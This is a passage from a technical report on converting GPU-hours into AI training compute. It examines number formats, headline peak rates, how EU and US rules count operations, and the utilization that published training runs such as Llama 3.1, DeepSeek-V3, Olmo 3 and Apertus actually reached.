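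Ranking machines by FP64 speed can also put them in the wrong order for training. An MI250X module is about 1.4 times as fast as an H100 in ordinary-core FP64 but has only 39% of the H100's BF16 speed. A Blackwell Ultra GPU is seven times slower in FP64 than an A100, a chip two generations older, but eight times faster in BF16. For training, a machine's FP64 speed is useful mainly for identifying which chips it contains.

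### Headline "AI exaflops"

Announcements of new machines, by contrast, usually overstate the peak rate available for training. An exaflop here means 10^18 FLOP/s, and the prefix "AI" generally means that the figure is for a low-precision number format, often with sparsity included. The data sheet for the DGX GH200, a system of 256 GH200 units, advertises "1 exaFLOPS of FP8 AI performance" (Nvidia (2023)). Multiplying 256 by the chip's sparse FP8 rate of 3,958 TFLOP/s gives 1.01 exaflops, so the advertised figure includes sparsity. The system's dense peak is 0.51 exaflops in FP8 and 0.25 exaflops in BF16.

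Isambard-AI has 5,448 GH200 units and a headline speed of 21 AI exaflops. That is about 3,850 TFLOP/s per unit, close to the sparse FP8 rate. The machine's peak depends on the number format as follows.

| Isambard-AI, all 5,448 GH200 units | Peak, exaFLOP/s |
|---|---|
| FP8 with sparsity | 21.6 |
| FP8 | 10.8 |
| BF16 | 5.4 |
| FP64 on Tensor Cores | 0.37 |
| FP64 on ordinary cores | 0.19 |

At its headline speed, the whole machine would pass 10^25 FLOP in five and a half days, but at its dense BF16 peak it would need more than three weeks. If another machine's headline speed divided by its number of chips matches the chip's sparse FP8 rate, its dense BF16 peak is a quarter of the headline. A machine built from GB200 racks and advertised with sparse 4-bit arithmetic would have a headline rate of about 20 PFLOP/s per GPU, eight times its dense BF16 peak.

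### Dies, superchips and racks

The third common error is to multiply hours on one unit by the speed of another, such as die-hours on Frontier by the speed of a whole MI250X module. AMD's figure of 383 TFLOP/s in BF16 is for the two-die module, so the rate for one die-hour is 191.5 TFLOP/s.

Nvidia's product names create the same problem. A GH200 contains one GPU, a GB200 contains two, and the GH200 NVL2 is a pair of GH200s. On the GH200 data sheet, 1,979 is both the sparse BF16 speed of one GH200 and the dense BF16 speed of the NVL2 pair, so the figure is ambiguous without its column heading. The GB200's listed BF16 speed of 10 PFLOP/s is four times the dense speed of one of its GPUs, because it covers both GPUs and assumes sparsity. Its listed FP8 speed of 20 PFLOP/s is eight times the dense BF16 speed of one GPU. AMD's brochure likewise lists the speed of one MI355X next to that of a "platform"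 of eight.

### From 32-bit to 4-bit training

According to Epoch AI, developers typically trained models in 32-bit numbers until about 2019. They have since moved to shorter formats because these run faster and use less memory. Erben and colleagues described 16-bit formats as the industry standard in 2025, at least among developers who publish their methods, and 8-bit training as promising.

A floating-point number consists of a sign, an exponent that sets its size and a mantissa that holds its digits. FP32 has 8 exponent bits and 23 mantissa bits. BF16 keeps all 8 exponent bits but cuts the mantissa to 7, so it covers about the same range with much coarser steps. FP16, the other 16-bit format, has finer steps but a smaller range, with a maximum of 65,504. FP8 has only 7 bits to divide between exponent and mantissa, so a training program must keep rescaling numbers to fit the range.

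This works because developers shorten the numbers only where it saves the most time. In mixed-precision training, the chip does the large matrix multiplications in a short format and keeps a master copy of the parameters in FP32. Training needs the master copy because each step changes a parameter only slightly. BF16 numbers just above 1 are about 0.008 apart, so adding 0.001 to a parameter of 1.0 rounds back to 1.0 and the update is lost. In FP32 the gap is about 0.0000001, so the update is kept.

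The Chinese company DeepSeek used FP8 for most of the matrix multiplications in its V3 model, which it trained on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Its technical report (2024) lists the parts that stayed in BF16 or FP32: the word embeddings, output layer, attention calculations, normalization steps and the part that chooses which experts process each token. These parts involve relatively little arithmetic. Erben and colleagues ignore FP32 work on individual numbers when they calculate training compute because it also involves relatively little arithmetic.

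NVFP4, Nvidia's 4-bit format for Blackwell chips, can store a number only as 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6, or the negative of one of these. Every block of 16 numbers shares an 8-bit scale factor, so storage averages 4.5 bits per number. If the largest number in a block is 0.12, the chip sets the scale to 0.02, because 6 × 0.02 = 0.12. A value of 0.045 then becomes 2.25 when divided by the scale, rounds to 2, and comes back as 0.04. A value of 0.004 becomes 0.2 and rounds to 0. A single unusually large number can therefore cause smaller numbers in its block to round to 0.

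Nvidia researchers worked on that problem in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025). Before rounding, their method applies a random transformation to each block of numbers to spread out large values. It also rounds some numbers up or down at random, so that errors cancel on average, and keeps the most sensitive layers in a longer format. They trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens and reported accuracy comparable to that of an FP8 run. By the architecture formula, the run took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, which is above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. This is good evidence that 4-bit training can work above that threshold, but it comes from a single model trained by the company that sells the chips.

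### How much faster shorter formats are in practice

Nvidia's H100 white paper lists FP8 throughput at twice that of 16-bit arithmetic, but training runs gain less. *Supercharging Training using float8 and FSDP2* (2024), by engineers at IBM and Meta, reports up to 50% more throughput with FP8 than with BF16 on H100s, with no loss of accuracy in their tests.

The gap is expected if FP8 speeds up only matrix multiplication. If that takes a share m of the time in a BF16 run and FP8 halves it, the whole run becomes 1 / (1 − m/2) times as fast. A 50% gain corresponds to an m of two thirds, with the remaining third going to communication, memory traffic and higher-precision operations. In the same run, 4-bit arithmetic at four times the BF16 speed would only double the overall training speed.

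Nvidia's projections suggest a similar shortfall. The company projects that GPT-3 will train up to four times faster on H100s than on A100s, and it credits FP8 with part of the gain. But the H100's FP8 peak is 6.3 times the A100's BF16 peak. The H100's BF16 peak is already 3.2 times the A100's, so FP8 and a faster network together add at most another 26%.

Nvidia projects that about 32,800 Blackwell GPUs will train four times faster than the same number of H100s. Blackwell's peak rate is only 2.5 times the H100's at the same precision, so other changes must account for the remaining factor of 1.6. Nvidia does not state the number format of the H100 run, so it is impossible to tell how much of that factor comes from shorter numbers. Both figures are also projections by the seller, so the IBM and Meta measurement deserves more weight.

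At the reference utilization of 35% of the BF16 peak, an H100 delivers 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. If FP8 makes it run 1.5 times as fast, it delivers about 1.9 × 10^18 FLOP, which is 26% of the FP8 peak. A utilization percentage is therefore only meaningful alongside the peak rate it was measured against. Multiplying a percentage measured against the BF16 peak by the FP8 peak rate doubles the result.

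### How the law counts shorter numbers

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision", so a 4-bit multiplication adds as much to a model's total as a 32-bit one. The AI Act's definition of a floating-point operation also sets no minimum number of bits.

Under this rule, training in FP8 can take a model past a compute threshold in fewer GPU-hours. A grant of 5 million H100-hours yields about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the reference conversion. It yields 9.3 × 10^24 if FP8 is 1.5 times as fast, and would yield 1.25 × 10^25, above the EU's systemic-risk threshold, if FP8 doubled the speed. The model's training compute rises only if the grant holder uses the time saved to train a bigger model or to train on more data. The architecture formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, has no term for precision, so a project that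 trains the same model on the same data in FP8 reports the same compute and finishes earlier.

Numerical precision matters most when a provider estimates compute from hardware. The guidelines define H as the "peak theoretical performance" of the chips without naming a number format or mentioning sparsity, but their worked examples use dense 16-bit peaks. For a model that took 200,000 A100-hours, the Commission estimates about 10^23 FLOP, assuming 300 TFLOP/s (rounded down from 312) and 50% utilization. For one that took 370,000 H100-hours, it estimates 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP, assuming 989 TFLOP/s and the same utilization. A provider who used the sparse peaks would depart from the Commission's practice and double its estimate. Since the Commission allows an error of 30%, an estimate made with the wrong format would usually fall outside the margin.

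Runs that mix formats have no single peak. When work in different formats shares a GPU, Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak of the shortest format, and accept that this may overstate the total. If a run does a share s of its operations in FP8 and the rest in BF16, the FP8 peak is 2 − s times the true ceiling. With 80% of operations in FP8, the overstatement is 20%, and it stays within the Commission's margin if at least 57% are in FP8. A provider that has measured its actual throughput does not need this shortcut.

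The Commission counts operations the same way Epoch AI does in its database. In *Measuring Training Compute*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, also recommends treating all operations alike. It argues that capabilities depend mainly on the number of operations, although it acknowledges that the computing workload differs with precision.

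California's SB 53 counts "integer or floating-point operations" and has no weighting by bit length. Read plainly, it matches the EU rule that each operation counts as one, whatever its format. New York, Illinois and the proposed federal FRONTIER Act also set their thresholds as a number of operations. No US state has published detailed instructions like the Commission's, so American developers have to rely on the wording. Because SB 53 includes the word "integer", a run that used 8-bit integers would clearly count in California. The EU text lacks the word, but a provider would have a weak argument that integer arithmetic falls outside it, because the Commission's instructions are to count "all operations".

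### Weighting operations by their length

US export controls treat precision differently. Since October 2023 they have rated chips by Total Processing Performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. The formal definition is

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

where MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions, and the 2 counts each of them as two operations. In practice TPP is the dense peak in TFLOP/s times the bit length, taken for whichever format gives the highest score. The H100 scores about 15,800 in BF16 (989 × 16) and about the same in FP8 (1,979 × 8). The A100 scores 4,992, just above the 4,800 at which the 2023 rules began to restrict exports of data-centre chips.

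A chipmaker cannot change a GPU's score by quoting a different number format, as long as halving the bits doubles the speed. A GB200 GPU scores 40,000 in BF16, FP8 or NVFP4. A GB300 GPU scores 60,000 because its dense 4-bit rate is 15 PFLOP/s, six times its BF16 rate. However, an hour of BF16 training has the same ceiling on both GPUs.

Lawmakers could define training compute in the same way, which would help public computing programs. Suppose the EU line were 1.6 × 10^26 bit-weighted operations, equal to 10^25 operations at 16 bits. An H100-hour at peak would then count the same in BF16 as in FP8, so a computing centre could judge a grant from the number and type of its chips without asking how the holder plans to train. The threshold would also keep pace with hardware and cost. When all operations count equally, each move to a shorter format lets a smaller budget reach 10^25. Erben and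 colleagues see the link between compute and money as an advantage of a compute threshold, because it directs regulation towards the developers with the most resources.

However, weighting would let a developer lower its legal total without making a weaker model. A model trained with 3 × 10^23 operations in BF16 is above the Commission's threshold for general-purpose models. If the developer trained the same model on the same data in NVFP4, with every operation at 4 bits, the weighted count would be 0.75 × 10^23, below the threshold. The NVFP4 results suggest that the two models would perform about equally well, so the law would treat them differently for reasons unrelated to risk.

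Whether to weight operations by bits or count them equally depends on how much less an operation contributes to a model when its numbers are shorter. If a 4-bit operation contributed only a quarter as much as a 16-bit one, weighting by bits would be correct. In the published results for FP8 and NVFP4, the loss appears close to zero, at least when the sensitive parts stay in longer formats, and on that evidence equal counting is the better rule for models. It probably has a limit, since numbers of one or two bits discard so much information that a model may need more parameters or data to compensate, and equal counting would then overstate what the run achieved.

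Export officials use TPP to rate chips before anyone knows what the buyers will do with them, so it helps that TPP stays almost constant across number formats. A model threshold instead applies to a particular training run, and the developer knows which format that run uses. If shorter formats push too many modest projects above 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can raise the threshold, which would be simpler than asking every provider to track how many bits went into each operation.

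## What share of the peak rate do real training runs reach?

Large training runs with published hours have averaged 30–35% of their chips' BF16 peak rate over all those hours. Developers typically report about 40% for the time when a large run is going smoothly. The reference conversion assumes 35%, and a range of 20–50% covers most of the runs described below.

### Three measures called utilization

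Monitoring tools such as Nvidia's nvidia-smi show "GPU utilization", the percentage of time in which the GPU was running at least one program. It doesn't measure how much arithmetic the GPU does. A GPU that spends a second waiting for memory in the middle of a calculation counts as busy for that second. According to *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026), GPU utilization can stay high while the useful work drops.

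Hardware FLOP utilization (HFU) is the number of operations the chip performed, divided by the number it could have performed at its peak rate in the same time. Model FLOP utilization (MFU) counts only the operations that the model's mathematics requires, so it leaves out any work the chip repeats. Engineers calculate it from the training speed:

MFU = (tokens per second × FLOP per token) / (number of GPUs × peak rate)

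The U in the hardware formula should be an MFU averaged over the same hours used in the formula. Otherwise the result will not match that of the architecture formula.

Using the busy figure instead can be a large mistake. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, took 30.84 million H100-hours, according to the model card reproduced in Microsoft Azure's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*. Suppose the monitoring tools had shown 95% throughout. Entering that in the hardware formula gives

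30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600 s × 989 × 10^12 FLOP/s × 0.95 ≈ 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP

which is above the 10^26 threshold in California, New York and Illinois. Meta's budget for the main training run was 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), so the busy figure overstates the compute 2.7 times.

Published MFUs also differ because developers count the FLOP per token in different ways. The architecture formula's 6 × parameters leaves out most of the arithmetic of attention, the step in which a model compares each token with others in the text. That arithmetic per token grows with the length of text the model processes at once. For the 8-billion-parameter model in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026), trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, the parameters account for 45.0 billion FLOP per token, and attention adds 12.9 billion, or 29% more. The effect is smaller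 for big models. NVIDIA counts 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for 8,192 tokens of Llama 3.1 405B, which is 9% more than the architecture formula gives.

*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's 7-billion-parameter model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each H100, with an MFU of 43%. The simple formula, 6 × parameters × tokens, gives 33% for the same speed, and attention probably explains most of the gap. The percentages below use the simple formula unless they come directly from a developer.

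An MFU can exceed 100% if it is calculated from the peak rate of a longer number format than the one in use. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* divides the speed of 4-bit training by the BF16 peak, which is a fair way to compare formats but doesn't measure how fully the training uses the 4-bit circuits.

### Where the speed goes

**Memory.** A chip can only compute with numbers that have arrived from its memory, and an H100's memory delivers about 3.35 terabytes per second. Adding two long lists of BF16 numbers moves six bytes per addition (four in and two out), which limits the chip to about 0.56 TFLOP/s, less than 0.1% of its peak. Multiplying large matrices is much faster because the chip uses each number many times after loading it. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering dangerous material out of training data, cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the most an H100 can achieve on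 matrix multiplication, or 80% of its peak.

Small models also lose speed to fixed overhead in each training step, such as the time spent starting programs on the GPU. This overhead takes up a larger share of the step when the model does little arithmetic. *Neurograf v1* (2026) reports that, in a family of five Romanian-language models trained on four H100s, utilization rose with model size, then declined for the largest, which has 6 billion parameters.

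**Communication between GPUs.** GPUs that train one model together must exchange results at every step. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the overhead at about 10–15% for a common method on 64 GPUs. It also warns that on a cluster of 512 GPUs, network congestion can make a job two to three times slower if it is scattered over randomly chosen nodes. Good engineering limits the loss on larger systems. Meta reported an MFU of 43% for Llama 3.1 405B on 8,192 GPUs and 41% on 16,384, and attributed the drop to smaller batches per group of GPUs.

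**Pipeline idle time.** Developers of very large models often give different layers to different GPUs, which then work like an assembly line. The GPUs at the end of the line have nothing to do when a batch starts, and those at the front have nothing to do when it finishes. The idle time, as a fraction of working time, is

(P − 1) / (V × M)

where P is the number of positions in the line, M is the number of small batches that go through it in one step, and V is the number of separate groups of layers at each position. With four positions, ten small batches and one group each, the idle time is 3/10, or 30%. Giving each position two groups, as Meta's schedule does in an example with these numbers, halves it to 15%.

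Developers can also avoid much of the delay from communication by doing it while the GPUs calculate. *MLSYSIM* (2026), a simulator of AI training, estimates that communication and pipeline idle time together reduced the training speed of Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 GPUs by only about 7%. Its overall MFU of 39.1% agrees with Meta's figures, but this is weak confirmation because the simulation assumed an efficiency of 42% at the start.

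**Recomputation.** The backward pass needs intermediate results from the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so many developers discard some and calculate them again when needed. If F is the work of one forward pass, a training step normally takes 3F, because the backward pass takes 2F. Recomputing the whole forward pass raises the total to 4F. The extra F counts toward HFU but not MFU.

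*Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (2026) reports an MFU of 26% for an 8-billion-parameter image and video generation model on 256 GB200 GPUs, while the chips' own counters measured 34%. Adding the recomputed pass to the model's count raised the MFU to 33%, which closed most of the gap. *MLSYSIM* cites a similar gap for a run on 6,144 of Google's TPU v4 chips, with an HFU of 57.8% and an MFU of 46.2%. This loss does not affect every run, since Meta trained Llama on 8,192-token sequences without recomputation.

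Software that counts operations is not always reliable either. Marius Hobbhahn tested a profiler, a tool that records what a GPU does, on 13 image-recognition models. It counted one operation 16 times and missed others.

Slow data loading leaves GPUs idle while they wait for the next batch of text from storage. Padding, the blank tokens that developers add so that documents of different lengths fit one batch, also wastes compute. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) used padded documents in one stage and found that much of that stage's compute went to padding. GPUs process padding at full speed, so an MFU that counts blank tokens as text does not reflect this waste.

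**Checkpoints.** A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model that lets training continue after a failure. (Recomputation, also called "activation checkpointing", is a different technique.) For Llama 3.1 405B, each GPU saved up to 4 GB, so 16,384 GPUs saved at most about 66 TB. Meta's storage could sustain 2 TB per second, so saving 66 TB would take about 33 seconds. If training stopped for that long every half hour, it would lose about 2% of its time. Some developers, including the Olmo team, write checkpoints in the background to avoid the pause.

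**Failures and restarts.** A single broken GPU can stop a job that uses thousands. During 54 days of training Llama 3.1 405B, Meta counted 466 interruptions, more than eight a day. It had planned 47 of them, and it traced about 78% of the rest to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. After each failure, the developers lose the work done since the last checkpoint, and the job takes time to get back to full speed. Meta still spent more than 90% of the elapsed time on useful training, mostly because recovery was automatic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% at steady speed and 18% including the slow steps after restarts.

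A published MFU includes only the losses that occurred while the developers were measuring it. Most measure the speed of training steps, which leaves out the time between runs.

| Loss | Effect on the busy figure in monitoring tools | In an MFU measured during training steps? |
|---|---|---|
| Slow memory | Little or none | Yes |
| Communication | Often little, since a program is running during the wait | Yes |
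| Pipeline idle time | Varies | Yes |
| Recomputation | None | Yes, but HFU leaves it out |
| Late data | Lower | Usually |
| Padding | None | Only if the developers leave blank tokens out of the count |
| Checkpoint pauses | Lower | Often not |
| Failures and restarts | Lower, or no reading | No |

All of these losses reduce the training compute that a grant delivers, because the holder pays for the reserved hours.

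### FLOP per GPU-hour in large runs

Dividing the total FLOP from the architecture formula by the GPU-hours gives the FLOP per GPU-hour, and dividing that by the GPU's peak FLOP per hour gives the utilization. This method doesn't rely on a reported MFU, but it requires the developers to publish the number of active parameters, tokens and GPU-hours.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 405 × 10^9 × 15.6 × 10^12 ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as Meta's budget. Dividing by 30.84 million GPU-hours gives 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 35% of the peak. Meta's own figures imply a similar share. An MFU of 41% multiplied by 90% effective time is 37%, or about 34% if Meta's MFU includes attention arithmetic, as Nvidia's count does.

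At 16,384 GPUs, 30.84 million GPU-hours would take about 78 days. Some accounts say the run took 54 days, but that is the period for which Meta published its failure statistics. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days comes to only 21 million GPU-hours, and dividing the compute by those hours gives a utilization of 50%, higher than the best MFU Meta reported.

DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion parameters active per token, which comes to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), pre-training took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800, which has the same BF16 peak as the H100. That is 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 35% of the BF16 peak.

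DeepSeek's GPU-hour total may leave out some lost time. The report also gives a rate of 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens, which comes to exactly 2.664 million GPU-hours for 14.8 trillion tokens. This suggests that DeepSeek calculated the total from the training speed instead of adding up the time it had reserved. The missing time may be small, because no failure forced the developers to return to an earlier checkpoint. The total also excludes earlier research and test runs.

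Olmo 3 32B is the best documented of the large runs because its developers published the calendar time, including crashes. They trained it on 5.5 trillion tokens, using 512 H100s for about 9.5 days and then 1,024 for another 35 days. The run used about 977,000 GPU-hours and performed 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 1.08 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 30% of the peak. At the published speed of 1,960 tokens per second per GPU, it would have needed only 779,000 GPU-hours, so crashes and slow periods took about a fifth of the reserved time. The team's MFU of 41% is correct for a run in progress, but a grant holder who applied it to all the reserved hours would overstate the compute by about a third.

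The developers' later paper, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), gives about 1.05 million GPU-hours for the 32B pre-training run. This is higher than the first paper's figure, probably because it includes two short further stages that the first paper describes separately. Adding those stages would bring the first paper's total to about 1.04 million.

The whole project, from the start of training to the evaluation of the finished reasoning model, took 56 days on 1,024 GPUs, or about 1.4 million GPU-hours. If we count only the FLOP from pre-training and the two short stages, the cluster averaged 8.1 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour, or 23% of its peak. The remaining hours were used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, trial runs and evaluation.

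### FLOP per GPU-hour in smaller runs

Smaller projects vary more. *LinMix* (2026), a study of how to mix training data, used ordinary training code without special tuning on GH200 GPUs. Its 1-billion-parameter model reached 23% of the peak, and its 4-billion-parameter model reached 32%. The models in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, also on GH200s, reached 36% with 1.7 billion parameters and 40% with 3 billion. The developers of Neurograf reported 9.06 × 10^21 FLOP over 5,682 hours, or 45% of the peak, on a single set of four GPUs.

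The highest share is 56% of the peak, from *Deep Ignorance*, which measured 558 TFLOP/s per GPU on 128 H100s. The paper calculated its GPU-hours from that speed, so the figure leaves out interruptions. The lowest is 20%, from *EngGPT2* (2026), which used about 250,000 GPU-hours on the older A100 and calculated a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP from the measured speed of each stage.

| Run | GPU-hours | Total FLOP | FLOP per GPU-hour | Share of BF16 peak |
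|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million H100 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 1.23 × 10^18 | 35% |
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 2.66 million H800 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.23 × 10^18 | 35% |
| Olmo 3 32B, pre-training | 977,000 H100 | 1.06 × 10^24 | 1.08 × 10^18 | 30% |
| EngGPT2 | 250,000 A100 | 5.7 × 10^22 | 2.3 × 10^17 | 20% |
| *Deep Ignorance* | 15,600 H100 | 3.1 × 10^22 | 2.0 × 10^18 | 56% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 3B | 6,300 GH200 | 9.0 × 10^21 | 1.43 × 10^18 | 40% |
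| Neurograf, five models | 5,700 H100 | 9.1 × 10^21 | 1.59 × 10^18 | 45% |
| *LinMix*, 4B | 1,700 GH200 | 1.9 × 10^21 | 1.13 × 10^18 | 32% |
| *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, 1.7B | 790 GH200 | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1.29 × 10^18 | 36% |
| *LinMix*, 1B | 233 GH200 | 1.9 × 10^20 | 8.2 × 10^17 | 23% |

These are hours for finished runs, and a project usually needs more. *LinMix* estimates its total use at about 51,000 GPU-hours, of which 34,000 went to the reported experiments and the remaining third to preliminary work and failed jobs.

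### Mixture-of-experts models

DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion total parameters. Using all of them in the formula, instead of the 37 billion active ones, gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would require each H800 to run at more than six times its BF16 peak. A utilization above 100% is a good sign that someone has counted inactive parameters, at least for a run in 16-bit numbers.

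Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* that training the model takes about 250 billion FLOP per token, compared with 2,448 billion for Llama 3.1 405B. The same grant could therefore train DeepSeek-V3 on about ten times as many tokens. This would not raise the FLOP per GPU-hour, which tends to be lower for mixture-of-experts models because the experts sit on different GPUs and each token's data has to travel to its experts and back in every mixture-of-experts layer. These transfers are slower on the H800 than on the H100 because Nvidia cut the speed of the links between GPUs in a server from 900 to 400 GB/s. DeepSeek limited each token to experts on at most four servers and overlapped communication with calculation, but still had to use up to 20 of each GPU's processing units to move data.

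DeepSeek-V3 matched Llama's 1.23 × 10^18 FLOP per hour with the help of FP8, while Llama's developers used BF16. IBM and Meta engineers found in their own tests that FP8 made training 1.5 times as fast. If DeepSeek's run gained as much, it would have reached only about 23% of the BF16 peak without FP8. The actual run reached 17% of the FP8 peak. Beam's developers, who also count only the parameters active for each token, report the 18–21% mentioned above. Two models are not much evidence, but a grant holder who plans to train a mixture-of-experts model in BF16 should probably assume 20–30%.

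### Long texts and reinforcement learning

Utilization often falls in the stages after the main run. Llama's MFU fell from 41% to 38% when Meta lengthened the training sequences from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens. The Beam model's MFU fell further, to 13.7% with sequences of 32,000 tokens and 7.7% with 512,000. Part of Beam's drop may arise because its developers don't count attention arithmetic, which was about 2% of the total in the main run but can grow considerably with longer sequences.

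Reinforcement learning also lowers utilization, because the model must write many answers, which a program or another model scores, before it can train on them. Writing is slow because the model produces one token at a time. To write one token for a single answer, the chip must load every active parameter, two bytes each in BF16, and do only two operations with it. An H100 loads 3.35 terabytes per second, so it can do at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, or 0.3% of its peak. Writing 64 answers at once spreads each load over 64 tokens and raises the limit to about 22%. Zhao and colleagues describe the speed of writing samples as a critical bottleneck in reinforcement learning.

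The architecture formula also needs a correction when a model trains on tokens it wrote. Writing a token takes only a forward pass, or 2 × parameters FLOP, and training on it takes another 6 × parameters. If the model trains once on every token it writes, the total is 8 × parameters per token, and the formula leaves out a quarter of it. The formula leaves out more if the developers discard some answers.

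The EngGPT2 developers measured post-training (fine-tuning and related work after the main run) separately. It used about 4,000 A100-hours to perform 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 8% of what the GPUs could have done at their peak rate. For Olmo 3 32B, reinforcement learning took about five days, including at least one lost to instability. The team later continued the best run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours.

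The effect depends on the share of hours spent on these stages. Post-training took 0.2% of DeepSeek-V3's hours but 16% of Olmo 3's 56 days. A project that spent 70% of its grant on pre-training at 35% of peak and 30% on reinforcement learning at 10% of peak would average 27.5% of peak.

### Why 35%

Epoch AI recommended 30% for large language models in 2022, based on a handful of reports. These included 25% for OpenAI's GPT-3 and 43–52% for runs in which researchers at Nvidia, Stanford and Microsoft were trying to maximize utilization. Google reported 56.5% for its LaMDA model. Epoch AI's later range of 30–50% fits most of the runs in the table, but it is somewhat high as a rule for reserved hours, because four of the ten runs are between 20% and 32% and only two are above 40%.

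Epoch AI's study of the growth of training compute had utilization figures for only 22 models. Among them, utilization rose by a factor of about 1.1 per year, which would take it from 30% in 2022 to about 44% in 2026. The runs disclosed in 2026 range from 18% to 45%, so raising the reference figure each year would be a mistake.

The European Commission's worked examples assume 50% of peak. Only *Deep Ignorance* exceeds that figure, and it leaves out interruptions. Overestimating is the safer mistake for a regulator because it makes providers check whether they have crossed a threshold, but it can also put a model on the wrong side of one. EngGPT2 used 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below the Commission's threshold of 10^23 for general-purpose models. At 50% of peak instead of the measured speeds, its 250,000 A100-hours would come to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP, above the threshold. At 35%, they would come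 to 9.8 × 10^22, just below it.

Assumptions of 30%, 35% and 40% each come within the Commission's 30% margin of error for seven of the ten runs in the table, while an assumption of 50% does so for three. The reason to choose 35% is that Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, the only two runs in the table with more than a fifth of the compute at the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, both reached 35%. Developers probably publish their hours more often when the run went well, which is a reason not to assume more than 35%.

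At 20–50% of peak, an H100-hour yields 7.1 × 10^17 to 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP. A grant of 5 million H100-hours comes to about 6.2 × 10^24 FLOP by the reference conversion, but could plausibly yield from 3.6 × 10^24 to 8.9 × 10^24. The lower half of the range suits untuned code, mixture-of-experts models in BF16 and projects with a lot of reinforcement learning. The upper half suits a tested program on a modest number of GPUs.

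The 35% assumption is less certain for Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The Beam developers used a lower-power version of Blackwell Ultra with a BF16 peak of 2,250 TFLOP/s, 2.3 times the H100's. At 18% of that peak, each GPU delivered about 1.46 × 10^18 FLOP per hour, only 17% more than the reference GPU-hour. The image and video model on GB200s reached an MFU of 26%. For a grant on Blackwell machines, 20–25% of the peak is a more cautious assumption until developers publish more runs.

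## What have training runs on public supercomputers got from their hours?

Language models trained on public supercomputers have mostly got less from a GPU-hour than the reference figure of 1.25 × 10^18 FLOP. The best documented, the Swiss model Apertus 70B, got about 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour while it was training, or 30% of the chips' BF16 peak. With overheads included, the figure could be as low as 7.1 × 10^17, or 20%. Two later runs on the same machine reached 16% and 24% of peak, and a small run on AMD chips reached 15%.

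### Two hour counts for Apertus 70B

ETH Zurich and EPFL, Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. They trained it on Alps, the centre's main machine, which has 10,752 GH200 units, four to a node. According to the model's technical report, *Apertus* (2025), the training text came to 15 trillion tokens. The architecture formula gives

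6 × 70 × 10^9 × 15 × 10^12 ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The developers' estimate is 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, about 7% higher, because they added up the operations in each layer, including attention. Both figures are below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25.

According to the same report, the main run used around 6 million GPU-hours, which works out at 1.05 × 10^18 FLOP per GPU-hour. The developers also estimate that the model could "realistically" be trained in about 90 days on 4,096 GPUs. That is 8.85 million GPU-hours, or 7.1 × 10^17 FLOP per GPU-hour.

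The figure of 6 million GPU-hours covers little except training. It leaves out loading the model onto the GPUs, the slow early period, failures and downtime, and the developers describe it as an underestimate. The training speed also suggests that the figure is mostly training time. The model trained at 723 tokens per second per GPU on 4,096 GPUs, and at that speed 15 trillion tokens take 5.8 million GPU-hours.

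The 8.85 million GPU-hours are a forecast for repeating the run with software that already works. At 723 tokens per second per GPU, 4,096 GPUs would finish in 59 days, so the 90-day estimate assumes that overheads take about a third of the time. The report's energy estimate of 5 GWh isn't independent evidence, because the developers evidently calculated it from the 90-day forecast. They assumed a draw of 560 watts per GH200, and at that draw 5 GWh is 8.9 million GPU-hours.

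The actual run also lasted roughly three months, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026), a paper by the centre's engineers and their partners. The run used between 2,048 and 4,096 GPUs at different times, so multiplying three months by 4,096 GPUs would overstate its GPU-hours. Six million GPU-hours over 90 days is an average of about 2,800 GPUs.

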